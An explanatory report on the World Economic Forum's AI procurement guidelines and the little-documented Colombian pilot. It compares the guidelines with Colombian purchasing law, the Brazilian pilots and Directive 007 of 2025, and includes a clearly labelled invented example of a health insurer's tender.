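# Colombia and the piloting of the World Economic Forum's AI procurement guidelines

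## What are the World Economic Forum's AI procurement guidelines, and which Colombian bodies are involved?

In 2020 the World Economic Forum, a Swiss organisation that brings companies and governments together, published *AI Procurement in a Box*, a toolkit for governments that buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It centres on ten guidelines for how officials should plan a purchase, question bidders and supervise the product after delivery. The Forum named Colombia, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates in the toolkit as among the governments with which it planned to hold pilots.

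Very little information about the Colombian pilot is public. The World Economic Forum's web page for the toolkit has sections on the pilots in Britain and Brazil, but none on Colombia's. No published report of the Colombian pilot has been found, so its test projects and lessons remain unconfirmed.

The two Colombian institutions involved are C4IR.CO, a technology policy centre in Medellín that belongs to a Forum network, and Colombia Compra Eficiente, the national public procurement agency.

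### Why buying AI differs from buying ordinary software

A public body that buys payroll software can specify what the program must do and check on delivery that it does so. That check is much weaker for a machine learning system, which derives its rules from examples instead of a programmer's instructions, so its performance depends on the data. The Forum advises officials not to spend time discussing an AI purchase if no relevant data will be available.

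Errors can also affect some groups more than others. Fraud detection is one of the better-tested uses of AI in government, but the Forum rates it as potentially high-risk because poor data can lead an agency to target vulnerable groups disproportionately and because a false alarm can cost the person concerned a lot of money. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time overall may still make most of its mistakes on one small group, and the buyer will find this out only by asking for the error rates for each group.

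AI systems can also change after delivery. Suppliers retrain them on new data, and even an unmodified model can lose accuracy as the population it was built for changes. A single acceptance test is therefore not enough, so the Forum treats testing as ongoing work throughout the system's life.

Dependence on one supplier is an old problem in software, but it can be worse with AI because the supplier may hold the trained model, the data behind it and the knowledge needed to explain a result. An agency that loses such a supplier might struggle to account for decisions it has already made. According to the World Economic Forum's project page, *Unlocking Public Sector Artificial Intelligence*, officials who sense this tend to delay buying or to concentrate their purchases on a few known suppliers. Concentrating purchases in this way makes the dependence worse.

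Governments also usually have to explain a decision such as refusing someone a benefit, whereas a shop doesn't have to explain why it recommended the wrong shoes.

### Who wrote the guidelines, and when

The World Economic Forum's technology policy arm, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, started the project in November 2018, according to the overview page of *AI Procurement in a Box*. The first version, *AI Government Procurement Guidelines*, came out on 20 September 2019. The technology news site VentureBeat reported at the launch that the work had taken about ten months and that the Forum called the guidelines the first for any national government. The full toolkit followed on 11 June 2020, adding a workbook, a module on difficulties that came up in early workshops, and case studies from the British pilot.

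World Economic Forum staff wrote the guidelines with fellows from the UK government's Office for AI, the consultancy Deloitte and the software company Salesforce. Splunk, which sells data-analysis software, was a partner in the workshops. The Forum credits five lead authors, including a fellow on loan from the Office for AI, another from Deloitte's Canadian AI practice, and a director of government affairs at Splunk.

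So companies that sell technology to governments helped write the advice on how governments should buy it. That does not make the advice bad, and parts of it (open licensing, outside audits) run against the interests of large vendors. But the illustrations use Google Cloud products and practices as models for human rights assessment, documentation and explainability, and the sample data governance framework is Deloitte's.

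Colombia had no visible part in drafting the guidelines. Over 18 months the project team held interviews, workshops and discussions in Dalian, Dubai, London, Manama, San Francisco, Tianjin, Toronto and Washington. The list of contributors includes two people from the Inter-American Development Bank but no Colombian organisation.

### The ten guidelines

The Forum put the ten in the rough order in which a buyer meets them. Several concern the request for proposals, the document in which a public body invites bids. In the 2020 text, they amount to the following instructions:

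1. Describe the problem or opportunity instead of prescribing a product, and leave room to test and revise what bidders offer.
2. State the public benefit, explain why AI might be relevant, and assess the risks before the purchase begins.
3. Check the purchase against national strategies for AI and technology, and learn from other agencies that have tried to buy similar systems.
4. Review the laws and codes of practice that govern the data and the intended use, and refer to them in the request for proposals.
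5. Find out whether the necessary data exist, who controls them, how to share them with bidders, and what access the agency will have to the data that the system uses and produces.
6. Disclose the known gaps and biases in the data, and require bidders to explain how they would deal with them.
7. Put together a diverse team that covers policy, data science, engineering, procurement, ethics and human rights, and demand suitable skills from the winning bidder too.
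8. Require enough documentation and explanation for outsiders to hold the agency to account and for people to contest a decision.
9. Arrange for testing, staff training and the transfer of knowledge to continue after delivery.
10. Approach a wide range of suppliers early, and insist on compatible systems and open licensing terms so that no single vendor can lock the agency in.

The first guideline departs furthest from an ordinary tender. The Forum's example is the GovTech Catalyst, a British scheme in which companies propose solutions to a problem submitted by a public body. Five companies receive up to £50,000 each to build a prototype in 12 weeks, and the best two then get up to £500,000 each to develop a product over 12 months. The buyer sees a working prototype before committing the larger sum, which makes sense for technology that is hard to judge from a written specification. This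 approach also takes more of the officials' time and needs a legal procedure that permits competition in stages. Whether Colombian selection methods permit this depends on purchasing law.

Guideline 2 calls for an early form of algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of whom an automated system may harm, and how, done before anyone uses it. The agency sets out what users need, which communities the system would affect, and what could go wrong, including unintended consequences. An official with the power to stop the project takes responsibility for the risks and decides whether to go ahead. The Forum concedes that the assessment cannot be complete until the agency knows which system it will buy, and advises officials to return to it at each decision point.

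Some of the guidelines conflict. Guidelines 8 and 9 call for documentation, audits and long-term support, which most burden the small firms that guideline 10 is meant to attract. Under guideline 8, the Forum also leaves buyers to choose between simple models such as decision trees, which are easier to explain, and neural networks, which may predict better.

The Forum's general answer to such conflicts is proportionality. A spam filter needs few safeguards, while systems for policing or social services need nearly all of them, including testing and close control of data. The Forum cites as a model Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which grades decisions on four levels, from those with brief and reversible effects to those with permanent ones. This is sensible, but it depends heavily on the initial grading, which each agency does for its own project. Agencies that know little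 about AI, the Forum's intended readers, are the most likely to grade their projects wrongly.

The text is also dated, because in 2020 the Forum described modern AI as requiring "a narrow domain and a concrete goal", which poorly describes the general-purpose language models that came later. Guideline 5 is harder to apply to these models, since a ministry that subscribes to a chatbot from a large foreign provider is unlikely to be able to inspect its training data. Under the 2020 text's fallback for off-the-shelf products, the supplier should justify any restriction and provide representative samples.

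### The workbook

The guidelines mostly cover what to do. The World Economic Forum explains how to do it in the workbook, which has five parts: a risk assessment tool, a user manual, a tool for writing specifications and evaluating bids, advice on getting started, and case studies.

The risk tool has eight questions, including how sensitive the data is, how good it is, and whether a human must check the results. Each answer leads to particular requirements for the request for proposals. For example, an agency that says it lacks the skills to judge the system's performance should ask bidders for, among other things, evidence of earlier uses, their position on independent audits, and a way to trace the system's operation from end to end. A matrix then plots where the data may be stored against how much of the processing the agency needs to understand. Its opposite corners are a custom or open-source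 system on the government's own infrastructure and a finished service that the supplier runs remotely.

The user manual turns each guideline into a checklist, with questions such as whether senior management has signed off the impact assessment and whether the scoring of bids gives real weight to ethics. The specification tool has sample questions for bidders, with notes on what a good answer contains. This tool is probably the most useful part for an official with a tender to write soon, because its text is the closest to being ready to use in one. According to the web page for the World Economic Forum's *Workbook*, the material draws on workshops and trials in the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A Spanish translation exists.

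All of the Forum's guidance is voluntary. The Forum has no authority over governments, and it describes the workbook's requirements and criteria as "for guidance purposes only". Colombian officials have to follow a guideline only if Colombian law or a body with the power to issue binding instructions makes it mandatory.

### C4IR.CO and Ruta N

C4IR.CO, Colombia's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, does not have that power. The Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, coined the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for the current wave of new technologies. The centre's job is to bring officials, companies and researchers together and to prepare material that regulators may choose to use.

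Jones (2019), in *Medellín to host Latin America's first Center for Davos' Fourth Industrial Revolution*, reported that President Duque announced the centre at the Forum's Davos meeting in January 2019. It opened the same year, according to Ruta N's handover slides, *Retos de la Cuarta Revolución Industrial* (2019). A Medellín official has since dated the first centre to 2016. That cannot be right, because the Forum launched its first such centre in 2017, in San Francisco.

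Ruta N is Medellín's innovation agency and the centre's host. It is legally a non-profit corporation, founded by the city, the utility company EPM and the telecommunications company UNE. A 2012 city council decision requires at least 7 per cent of the capital resources that EPM passes to the city each year from its ordinary surpluses to go to Medellín's science and innovation plan, and Ruta N spends that money. In the second half of 2023 the centre was a directorate inside Ruta N under Erez Zaionce. According to Ruta N's *Formato Único Acta de Informe de Gestión* (2024), the centre's remit was to exchange knowledge about AI, blockchain and the internet of things, and about the regulation these technologies need.

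Colombia's centre was not continuously part of the Forum's network. The Forum and the city announced an October launch in the World Economic Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Launch in Medellín, Colombia* (13 September 2024), in which the Forum executive Sebastian Buckup said he was delighted to "welcome back" Colombia's centre. The city's cooperation agency, ACI Medellín, also wrote in *The Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Colombia is once again* that the Forum had "re-established" the centre. Neither text gives a date or a reason for the interruption. Ruta N still had a directorate of that name at the end of 2023, so the break may have affected the tie to the Forum more than the office itself, but this is a guess.

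The centre is now called C4IR Medellín. Ruta N's *Reporte 2025 de articulación del C4IR Medellín* (2025) lists its lines of work as education, urban transformation and "GovTech", meaning technology for public administration, with AI as a part of all three. The two projects under GovTech are a review of open-data policy and work with a Forum platform that collects examples of digital government, so AI purchasing is not on the list. The centre still appears to be operating in 2026, since Ruta N planned to continue its digital-skills project for schools that year and the World Economic Forum's website still has a page for the centre, *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, Medellín*. The Forum announced the Colombian pilot in 2020, during the first centre's time, before the relaunch and the present programme.

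### Colombia Compra Eficiente

Decree-Law 4170 of 2011 created Colombia Compra Eficiente and attached it to the National Planning Department. The agency develops purchasing policy, negotiates framework agreements for goods and services that many public bodies buy, and answers questions about the general rules. It also runs SECOP, the electronic system in which public bodies record their contracts.

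The agency has limited power to compel public bodies. Law 2022 of 2020 authorises it to adopt standard tender documents, which public bodies under the general procurement statute must use wherever they apply. Its guides and answers to legal queries are not binding in the same way. The agency does not approve each purchase in advance, and it cannot punish officials who buy badly. The comptrollers carry out audits, and the Inspector General's office is mainly responsible for discipline. Some public bodies, including many state-owned companies, have their own contracting regimes and fall outside much of the general statute.

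Colombia Compra Eficiente could therefore publish all ten of the Forum's guidelines as a guide, but a ministry could lawfully ignore them. A guideline would become compulsory only if the agency wrote it into a standard document, within the limits of the procurement statute, or if the government or Congress changed the rules.

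## What is on record about the Colombian pilot, its test projects and its lessons?

The public record of the Colombian pilot consists of an announcement from June 2020, when the Forum published its toolkit and listed Colombia among the governments with which it planned pilots. No known source names a Colombian public body that took part or a purchase that served as a test case, describes any work by Colombia Compra Eficiente on the project, or reports results. The pilot may have gone ahead without a published account, ended after a workshop or two, or never started.

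The best one can do is check the publications where such a pilot ought to appear and judge how much each omission matters. National policy does not help, because the National Council of Economic and Social Policy (CONPES) approved Colombia's first AI policy, CONPES 3975, in November 2019, seven months before the Forum announced the pilot.

### Where the pilot ought to appear

The most significant omission of Colombia is in the World Economic Forum's own review of the toolkit after two years. *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) lists the United Kingdom, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, India and Brazil as places where pilots had happened, and the network's centres in Israel and Japan as exploring the toolkit. Colombia is on neither list, although Medellín had opened a centre in the same network in 2019. The white paper is largely about making the toolkit usable in poorer countries,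 so a second Latin American pilot would have been an obvious comparison with Brazil's. The Forum also had reason to list as many pilots as it could, because it was presenting the toolkit as one of the network's most replicated projects.

Colombia could have been one of the unnamed "other government partners" that the Forum said were adapting the recommendations to local conditions, but adapting them is less than piloting them. Most likely, Colombia had produced nothing by May 2022 that the Forum thought worth counting.

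*The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, a 2022 report by the OECD and the development bank CAF, found no procurement mechanisms tailored to AI among the governments of Latin America and the Caribbean. It listed Brazil, Chile, Trinidad and Tobago, and Uruguay as having more general purchasing measures that might help. Colombia is not in that group, though the OECD praises its online store, where public bodies can buy cloud services under framework agreements.

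This omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because the OECD's main text on procurement also leaves out the Brazilian pilots, which certainly took place. The text relied heavily on a survey of national digital government agencies and interviews with officials, which can easily miss a single test purchase by a hospital or a metro company.

Colombia's purchasing agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, published a study of AI purchasing in July 2026, *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues, 2026). Its section on the Forum describes the toolkit and traces it to British pilots and to workshops in Bahrain, India and the United Arab Emirates. Another section calls C4IR.CO a fundamental actor in Colombian AI and says it develops "projects and pilots", but names none and mentions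 no work on procurement. Neither section connects the centre with the toolkit. Elsewhere, the study describes the two Brazilian pilots in some detail.

On its face this is strong evidence, because the agency would have been the natural partner for a national pilot, and a Colombian test would have been more useful to its readers than a Brazilian one. However, the study's account of the centre is out of date and cites only the centre's website. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues consulted the site in October 2025 and describe the centre's old programme of work on AI, blockchain and the internet of things. By then the relaunched centre had spent months on education, urban transformation and technology for government. People who had run a pilot with the centre would probably have noticed the change.

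This makes a joint pilot between the agency and the centre less likely, but it also means that the agency was badly placed to know about a pilot that the centre ran with somebody else. The centre was housed in Medellín's innovation agency, so a city department or a municipal company could have tried a few guidelines without involving Bogotá. One of the Brazilian pilots took place in a public company, the São Paulo Metro, though it belongs to the state rather than the city.

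C4IR Medellin, the relaunched centre, lists no AI procurement pilot under any of its three lines of work in its *Articulation Report 2025* (2025), the English version of the report that Ruta N published in Spanish. But the report covers mainly one year's work and treats an agreement of September 2024 as the centre's beginning, so it shows only that the centre was not visibly continuing an earlier pilot in 2025.

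A pilot may still have taken place, since government projects often end without a report. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that a local centre has only limited control over a pilot, whose effect depends on high-level commitment from the organisation making the purchase. C4IR.CO could have trained officials but found no ministry willing to risk a real tender, leaving it with nothing to publish. Any record is most likely to survive on the old centre's website or in the Colombian press of 2020 to 2023, and the omissions above do not rule out one in either place.

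### Colombian projects that resemble the pilot

Several other projects are easy to mistake for this one. The closest is a Colombian trial of blockchain, a shared digital ledger whose entries are hard to alter, in the buying of school meals. The news site Global Government Forum covered the World Economic Forum's report on the trial in *Colombian blockchain trial cause for ‘cautious optimism’, says WEF* (2020), published in June, the same month as the AI toolkit. The trial used blockchain to protect an ordinary purchase from corruption, whereas the toolkit is about how to buy AI.

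Colombia Compra Eficiente also had procurement pilots of its own. *Innovative Procurement Colombia and Mexico*, by the consultancy IDOM, describes three in national public bodies. IDOM supported them while helping the agency write a policy on public procurement of innovation, in which the state describes a need that existing products do not meet and invites new solutions. This approach is close to the Forum's first guideline, but there is no known link between the three pilots and the Forum's missing test cases. IDOM presents them as a way to validate the innovation policy and gather lessons for other public bodies.

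C4IR.CO's data-exchange project with Medellín was about sharing data between organisations. The OECD notes that Colombia was also preparing a concept document for data marketplaces around the end of 2021. Better access to data would help a future buyer of AI, but neither project tested an AI purchase. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy, and the Forum planned a procurement sandbox, a protected setting for trying out ways of buying AI. It is unconfirmed whether Colombia joined it.

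### The pilots in Britain and Brazil

Much more is on record about pilots in other countries. The British ones involved the Food Standards Agency and the business department, and the Forum published case studies from them with the toolkit. The British government also published its own guidelines for AI procurement in 2020. As Bonilla Prieto and colleagues summarise them, they largely match the Forum's ten, as one would expect, since fellows from the UK's Office for AI helped write the Forum's. The British guidelines, which are not binding either, also tell officials to plan for what happens to the data and the model if the supplier leaves.

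Brazil's two 2021 pilots are the better comparison because they took place in Latin America and the World Economic Forum describes them at length. The Brazilian centre in the Forum's network ran both.

The first pilot was with the São Paulo Metro, which carries more than five million passengers a day. Over four years, track faults had interrupted service for 1,840 minutes (about 31 hours) and affected about 460,000 passengers. Much of the delay occurred because maintenance teams had to go onto the track. The Metro wanted a system that would monitor the rails continuously with sensors and high-definition cameras on the trains, and use machine learning to help engineers decide where maintenance was due. The pilot tested four guidelines: describing a need, following the relevant law, using mixed teams and contacting suppliers early.

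The Metro's product still had to be developed, which made an ordinary tender unsuitable. It therefore used a Brazilian procedure called *encomenda tecnológica* (technological order), which lets a public body commission something new when there is a real risk that the technology will not work. Brazil's federal audit court recommends that the request for proposals for these orders include a matrix of the risks that could cause the project to fail. The Brazilian centre adapted Canada's algorithmic impact assessment to Brazilian law and incorporated it into this existing risk analysis. According to the Forum, this was the first use of such an assessment in Brazil. The Metro published the assessment and the request for proposals on its website. An independent board of specialists examined the project's risks and helped narrow the gap in knowledge between the Metro and its suppliers.

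The Metro put the assessment into a document it already had to write, so nobody had to pass a law to make it possible. This modest step is probably the most useful part of the Brazilian record. However, a rail-inspection system is a fairly easy test for a method designed to find harm to people. Assessing a system that decides on welfare payments would be much harder.

The second pilot was with Hospital das Clínicas, the teaching hospital of the University of São Paulo and Brazil's largest health complex. The hospital had more than 60 separate information systems and wanted to use their data for teaching, research and innovation as well as care. In this pilot, the centre tested the guidelines on data access, bias and data quality, and accountability. The hospital started to build a data lake, a shared store for data from many sources. It also trained staff and set up or reorganised departments,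 including a laboratory to develop and test AI models. It began to write rules for anonymising health data and for the ethical review of algorithms, both those built by staff and those bought from suppliers.

The data lake was still unfinished in May 2022, although it had already helped train a model that supports the diagnosis of COVID-19 from lung X-rays. The hospital's "procurement" pilot was therefore mostly preparation for buying. That doesn't make it a failure, but a count of pilots includes both live tenders and database reorganisations.

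The main Brazilian lesson, which follows from the hospital's experience, is that a public body should check whether it has the infrastructure, staff, internal organisation and data to use AI before buying it. The Forum calls this "phase zero". People consulted in Brazil said that municipal bodies were much less likely to adopt AI than state or federal ones, mainly for technical reasons. Weak data also distorts competition. If a buyer cannot give bidders the data to train and test a model, the contract tends to go to an established company that already has some.

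The second difficulty the Forum raises is that Brazilian public bodies built most of their AI tools themselves. The campaign group Transparência Brasil had identified 44 tools in the public sector, of which at least 33 were built in-house. Five of the other 11 came from non-commercial partnerships with universities and research institutes. Procurement advice therefore applied to only a small part of the state's AI. The Forum recommends impact assessments for in-house systems too. The count dates from 2020, before public bodies could subscribe to commercial chatbots, so the share of bought systems has probably risen since.

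The centre also found that local officials wanted the guidelines adapted to Brazilian law. It assembled a group from government, industry, civil society and universities to write a national guide to buying AI, which came out in March 2022. Other parts of the white paper draw less on the pilots. For example, the Forum warns that officials who supervise an algorithm may come to approve whatever it produces, but it bases this on academic research rather than on events in São Paulo.

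The Brazilian evidence is also limited. The white paper's two lead writers were a Forum fellow on loan from the São Paulo State Attorney-General's Office and a project lead at the Brazilian centre, and the Metro's chief executive and others involved signed the foreword. The white paper contains no figures for the number of bids or for how well the finished system predicts faults. The pilots therefore show that a public body can apply the guidelines within Brazilian law, but not that it gets better AI by doing so. The Forum says that more evidence is needed on whether procurement can push the market towards safe and ethical products.

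Perhaps because of this, the Forum proposed measures for judging later pilots. They include how many guidelines a buyer applied in its request for proposals, how many bids it received, whether it carried out a risk assessment, how many times a year it would audit the model, and whether the national audit or digital authority took part. None of this information is public for Colombia. But the measures date from 2022, so a Colombian team working in 2020 or 2021 would not have had them to follow.

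## How do the guidelines fit Colombian public purchasing rules?

No known source describes how a Colombian pilot team adapted the guidelines to national law, so the only way to judge their fit is to compare them with the purchasing rules. Colombian law already requires, or at least allows, most of what the Forum recommends. The four practices that are harder to fit are describing a problem instead of a product, changing the system after the contract is awarded, talking to suppliers before the tender, and scoring how explainable a system's results are.

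### The steps of a purchase

The general procurement statute, *Ley 80 de 1993* (Congreso de la República, 1993), sets the basic rules. Law 1150 of 2007 reorganised the methods for choosing contractors, and Decree 1082 of 2015 supplies most of the detail.

A public body starts by entering the purchase in its annual plan, securing the budget and writing the preparatory studies. Decree 1082 requires the studies to describe the need, the object of the contract and its specifications, the selection method and its legal grounds, the estimated price, the criteria for choosing between bids, the risks, and the guarantees the contractor must give. The body must also analyse the market for what it is buying.

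Law 1150 requires the tender terms to identify the foreseeable risks and allocate them between the state and the contractor. In a public tender, officials and bidders go over this allocation together before the bids come in.

The purchasing body publishes the tender terms in draft and must answer comments on them. The comment period is ten working days for a public tender and five for an abbreviated selection or a merit contest. Officials first check whether bidders meet minimum requirements, such as experience and financial capacity, and then score the rest of each bid. Bidders can dispute the evaluation report before the award, which in a public tender takes place at a public hearing. During the contract, a member of the body's staff supervises the work, or an outside firm does if the job needs specialist knowledge.

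### The selection methods

Article 2 of Colombia's *Ley 1150 de 2007* (Función Pública, 2007) lists four purchasing methods and makes public tender the general rule. Congress added a fifth method in 2011 for the smallest purchases.

| Method | When it applies | Consequence for an AI purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Public tender | Whenever no exception applies | Suits a large custom system, since scoring can combine quality and price |
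| Abbreviated selection | Standard goods and services, contracts below a ceiling of 280 to 1,000 monthly minimum wages (depending on the body's budget), and some special cases | In a reverse auction for standard products, only price counts |
| Merit contest | Consultancy | Price cannot be scored, so it suits a feasibility study or an audit |
| Direct contracting | A closed list that includes emergencies, agreements between public bodies, professional services, a sole supplier, and science and technology | No competition, but the body must justify the exception |
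| Minimum value | Up to a tenth of the abbreviated-selection ceiling | The cheapest bid that meets the requirements wins, as with a few software licences |

The purchasing method therefore determines part of the AI policy. An agency that buys a chatbot by reverse auction cannot give bidders points for explainability or fair treatment of different groups, and can only make them minimum requirements.

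Direct contracting for science and technology is the most tempting exception. Decree 1082 defines these activities by reference to Decree-Law 591 of 1991, whose list includes research, new products, innovation projects that incorporate technology, and the transfer and adaptation of technology. The exception clearly covers a project to develop a new diagnostic model but not an annual subscription to a finished product. However, "adaptation of technology" is vague enough that an agency in a hurry could try to use it to justify the subscription.

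The sole-supplier exception allows an agency to contract directly with a company if only that company holds the rights to a system. An agency that neglects guideline 10 and becomes locked in to a vendor then has a legal reason not to hold a competition next time.

### Guidelines that match existing duties

Under Guideline 2, officials should state the public benefit, and this statement belongs in the description of the need. The guideline's risk assessment could go into the risk matrix. However, a typical matrix covers who pays if delivery is late or the exchange rate moves, while the Forum is concerned with the people a system misjudges. Officials can put both kinds of risk in one document, much as the São Paulo Metro did.

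Guidelines 3 and 4, on national strategies and relevant laws, mostly require research that a careful official would already do. The purchasing rules do not specifically call for the data inventory in guidelines 5 and 6, but officials can include one in the preparatory studies. Disclosing gaps in the data also protects the buyer, since a contractor who finds after signing that the data is much worse than described may have grounds to claim more money.

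Decree 1082 lets a public body hire outsiders for its evaluation committee, so it can form the mixed team that guideline 7 calls for. Contract supervision gives guideline 9 a legal basis until the contract ends. After that, the agency needs either staff who can test the system or a new contract with someone who can.

### Where the guidelines strain the rules

Law 80 requires tender rules to be objective, clear and complete, and to let bidders prepare offers of the same kind. If a tender describes only a problem, one company may propose a predictive model, another a set of fixed rules, and a third more staff training. Officials can reduce this difficulty by specifying the result and the test that every proposal must pass, while letting bidders choose the technique.

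The GovTech Catalyst's staged competition between prototypes is harder to reproduce because none of Colombia's ordinary competitive methods provides for it. An agency could pay for prototypes through science and technology contracts and then hold a separate tender for the finished system. But the companies that built the prototypes would start with an advantage, so the agency would have to publish enough of the results for others to compete.

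The principle that every bidder competed for the same contract limits changes after the award. Law 80 also caps additions at 50 per cent of the contract's initial value. Retraining a model is allowed if the tender terms announced it and the contract sets a price for it, but turning a system that sorts complaints into one that decides them would be a different purchase. Iteration is therefore lawful mainly when the buyer has planned it, so an agency buying its first AI system has to anticipate the changes it will need.

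Early talks with suppliers are less of a legal problem than many officials probably assume. Officials have a duty to analyse the market, which is hard to do without asking suppliers questions, and SECOP has a function for requesting information from them. But Colombian criminal law punishes officials who take an improper interest in a contract, and a private meeting with a supplier looks bad if that supplier later wins. Officials are much safer issuing a public request for information, asking every supplier the same questions and keeping a record of the answers.

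Explainability is hard to score under Law 1150, which requires officials to choose the best offer by precise and detailed weightings set out in the tender terms. A criterion such as "up to 15 points for a clear explanation" leaves too much to the evaluator's judgment, and a losing bidder would have good reason to complain. The agency can instead make documentation a minimum requirement, or measure whether people who read an explanation can do something useful with it.

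### Is existing law enough?

Díaz Díez (2025), a law professor at EAFIT University in Medellín, argues in *Inteligencia artificial en la contratación pública* that Colombian law already authorises the state to buy AI. He relies on the rules for the state's digital transformation and for electronic procurement. Decree 1078 of 2015, for instance, defines AI. He finds the definition unsatisfactory, but its presence makes it hard to maintain that AI is outside the law.

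Public procurement of innovation strengthens this case. Ruta N's *Guía práctica para la implementación de la CPI* says Colombia has recognised it since 2014. The guide, which is voluntary, divides the process into 21 steps. A public body identifies a need, searches for existing solutions and, if the search justifies it, consults the market. It then writes tender terms with innovation criteria, chooses a contract method, manages the work in short cycles and evaluates the result. This covers most of what the Forum recommends in guidelines 1, 9 and 10. However, the process is meant for needs that the market does not already meet, and many AI purchases are of products that several companies already sell.

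The argument against a good fit is that officials may be afraid to make innovative purchases. Ruta N reports that they fear investigation for wasting public money or exceeding their powers, and that nobody has clarified the technical or legal consequences when an innovation contract disappoints. Law 2069 of 2020 and Decree 442 of 2022 were supposed to help, but according to the guide, they do not adequately explain how to make such a purchase. The decree does not clearly define which needs qualify or set minimum criteria for the bodies that may use the procedure. Delays can also push a project past the end of the budget year, after which the agency may have to return the unspent money.

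Companies have little experience with the procedure either. In a survey that Ruta N cites, 54 per cent of small and medium-sized firms had not heard of public procurement of innovation. Of those that had, 8 per cent had taken part (under 4 per cent of all respondents). Among the participants, 45 per cent rated it as fair or poor.

Bonilla Prieto and colleagues also find no clear rules on which selection method and contract type suit AI. They attribute the heavy use of direct contracting partly to this gap.

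Both sides can be right, because officials can be allowed to buy AI without knowing which procedure to use or being protected if the system fails. But the evidence on officials' fear is mostly about perceptions, and Ruta N gives no count of officials punished for a failed innovation purchase. If such cases are rare, clear guidance and a few successful examples might help more than a new law.

### Joint Directive 007 of 2025

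Transparency is where Colombian rules have moved closest to the Forum's advice, and a court ruling prompted the change. In ruling T-067 of 2025, which concerned a request for the source code of the government's COVID-19 app, the Constitutional Court held that algorithmic transparency is an essential element of the right of access to public information. People should be able to find out how a public algorithm works and judge its performance. The court ordered the National Digital Agency and the offices of the Inspector General and the Ombudsman to issue minimum standards within six months. The two offices did so on 30 September 2025 in the Procuraduría General de la Nación y Defensoría del Pueblo's *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025).

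The directive applies to AI systems, to other automated systems that assist or replace human judgement, and to applications that collect sensitive personal data for tracking. A public body that buys or uses one must publish the system's name, purpose and developer, say whether it processes personal data, and tell people where to object. Stricter rules apply to sensitive uses such as allocating benefits, predicting fraud and diagnosing disease. For these, the body must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before deployment and publish the main findings, along with the factors the system considers, the measures to reduce risk and the origin of any training data. Much of guidelines 2 and 8 now has a counterpart in Colombian rules.

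Article 23 requires public bodies to ensure that any contract involving an algorithmic system has clauses that "insten" (urge) the supplier to provide the information the directive requires and to follow good development practices. Public bodies must include these clauses, but a supplier can still decline to explain its model because the clauses only urge it to do so.

Bonilla Prieto and colleagues correctly read article 23 as mandatory, with a deadline of about 30 March 2026. They also read it as making the standards enforceable against suppliers, which goes further than its wording, because a supplier's obligations are set by its contract.

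It is also debatable how far the directive binds public bodies. The Procuraduría General de la Nación and the Defensoría del Pueblo define a directive as an instrument that has binding effects within the public administration but, unlike an individual administrative decision, does not directly create rights or obligations. Article 23 operates within existing procurement law, so it cannot create a new selection method. A contract without the clause is probably still valid. However, the standards carry out an order of the Constitutional Court, and the Inspector General's office disciplines officials, so few will want to test how binding its directive is.

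An agency should write a stronger clause than article 23 requires, because it must publish the information whether or not its supplier cooperates. If a citizen requests the source code, the agency must either release it or give a meaningful explanation instead, and it may be unable to do either without contractual rights to the information.

### An invented example: a health insurer checks its claims

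Suppose a public health insurer receives a million claims a year from hospitals and clinics. Its auditors have time to review 40,000, chosen by experience, and find that 2,400 of them (6 per cent) are wrong. The insurer, its figures and its bidders are invented, and the example assumes that it buys under the general statute, which a real state-owned insurer might not.

The problem statement in the preparatory studies could read: "Help auditors find at least 6,000 wrong claims a year with the same 40,000 reviews, without delaying payment of correct claims." It does not mention machine learning. The insurer holds a public tender because the budget of 2,400 million pesos is above the ceiling for abbreviated selection and the product is not standard. Since the system predicts possible fraud, the stricter part of Directive 007 applies.

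The data check shows that past audits concentrated on city hospitals that had aroused suspicion, so a model trained on them would learn the auditors' habits as well as the signs of a wrong claim. The insurer therefore has auditors review a random sample of 10,000 claims, including 2,000 from rural clinics. They find that 300 claims are wrong, and the rate is 3 per cent both for rural clinics and for the rest. The insurer discloses this flaw in the tender terms and keeps the sample, with patients' names removed, for a blind test on its own computers.

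Each bidder's system picks the 400 most suspicious claims in the sample. At least 60 of those must actually be wrong, which corresponds to the target of 6,000 a year. The insurer then scores the bids using formulas published in advance. It would also have to add the points that Colombian law reserves for national goods and services and for certain kinds of bidder.

| Criterion | Formula | Bidder A | Bidder B |
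|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (30) | 30 × wrong claims found ÷ best result | 120 found: 30 | 100 found: 25 |
| Rural false alarms (15) | Rural rate ÷ urban rate: 15 points up to 1.25, 7 up to 1.5, otherwise 0 | 1.71: 0 | 1.13: 15 |
| Explanation (15) | 15 × share of 40 flagged claims where auditors find the suspect item from the explanation | 20 of 40: 7.5 | 32 of 40: 12 |
| Documentation and training (10) | 2 points for each of five listed items | 3 items: 6 | 5 items: 10 |
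| Price (30) | 30 × lowest price ÷ price offered | 1,800 million pesos: 30 | 2,250 million pesos: 24 |
| Total (100) | | 73.5 | 86 |

Bidder A is cheaper and finds more wrong claims, but it loses because of the row on rural false alarms. Without that row, A would win by 2.5 points, so A's lawyers would challenge it first. The insurer's defence is that it published the formula and the reason for it before anyone bid. However, the sample has only 2,000 rural claims, so B's true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.5. A larger rural sample would take more audit time but make the award easier to defend.

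The contract with B could then include these clauses:

- The supplier must provide all the information that Directive 007 requires the insurer to publish, within ten working days of a request, and must update it whenever the model changes.
- A flag only sends a claim to an auditor. The insurer may not refuse or delay a payment on the strength of a flag alone.
- The insurer repeats the blind test every three months on newly audited claims. If the system finds fewer than 60 wrong claims in its 400 picks, or the rural ratio exceeds 1.5, the supplier must correct it at its own expense and the insurer withholds a tenth of the quarterly fee until it does.
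- The price includes two retrainings a year. Each new version must pass the test before the supervisor approves its use.
- At the end of the contract, the supplier hands over the insurer's data, the audit results and the documentation in an open format, and the insurer may keep using the last approved version for 12 months while it holds a new tender.

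## What has Colombia Compra Eficiente done about AI purchases since?

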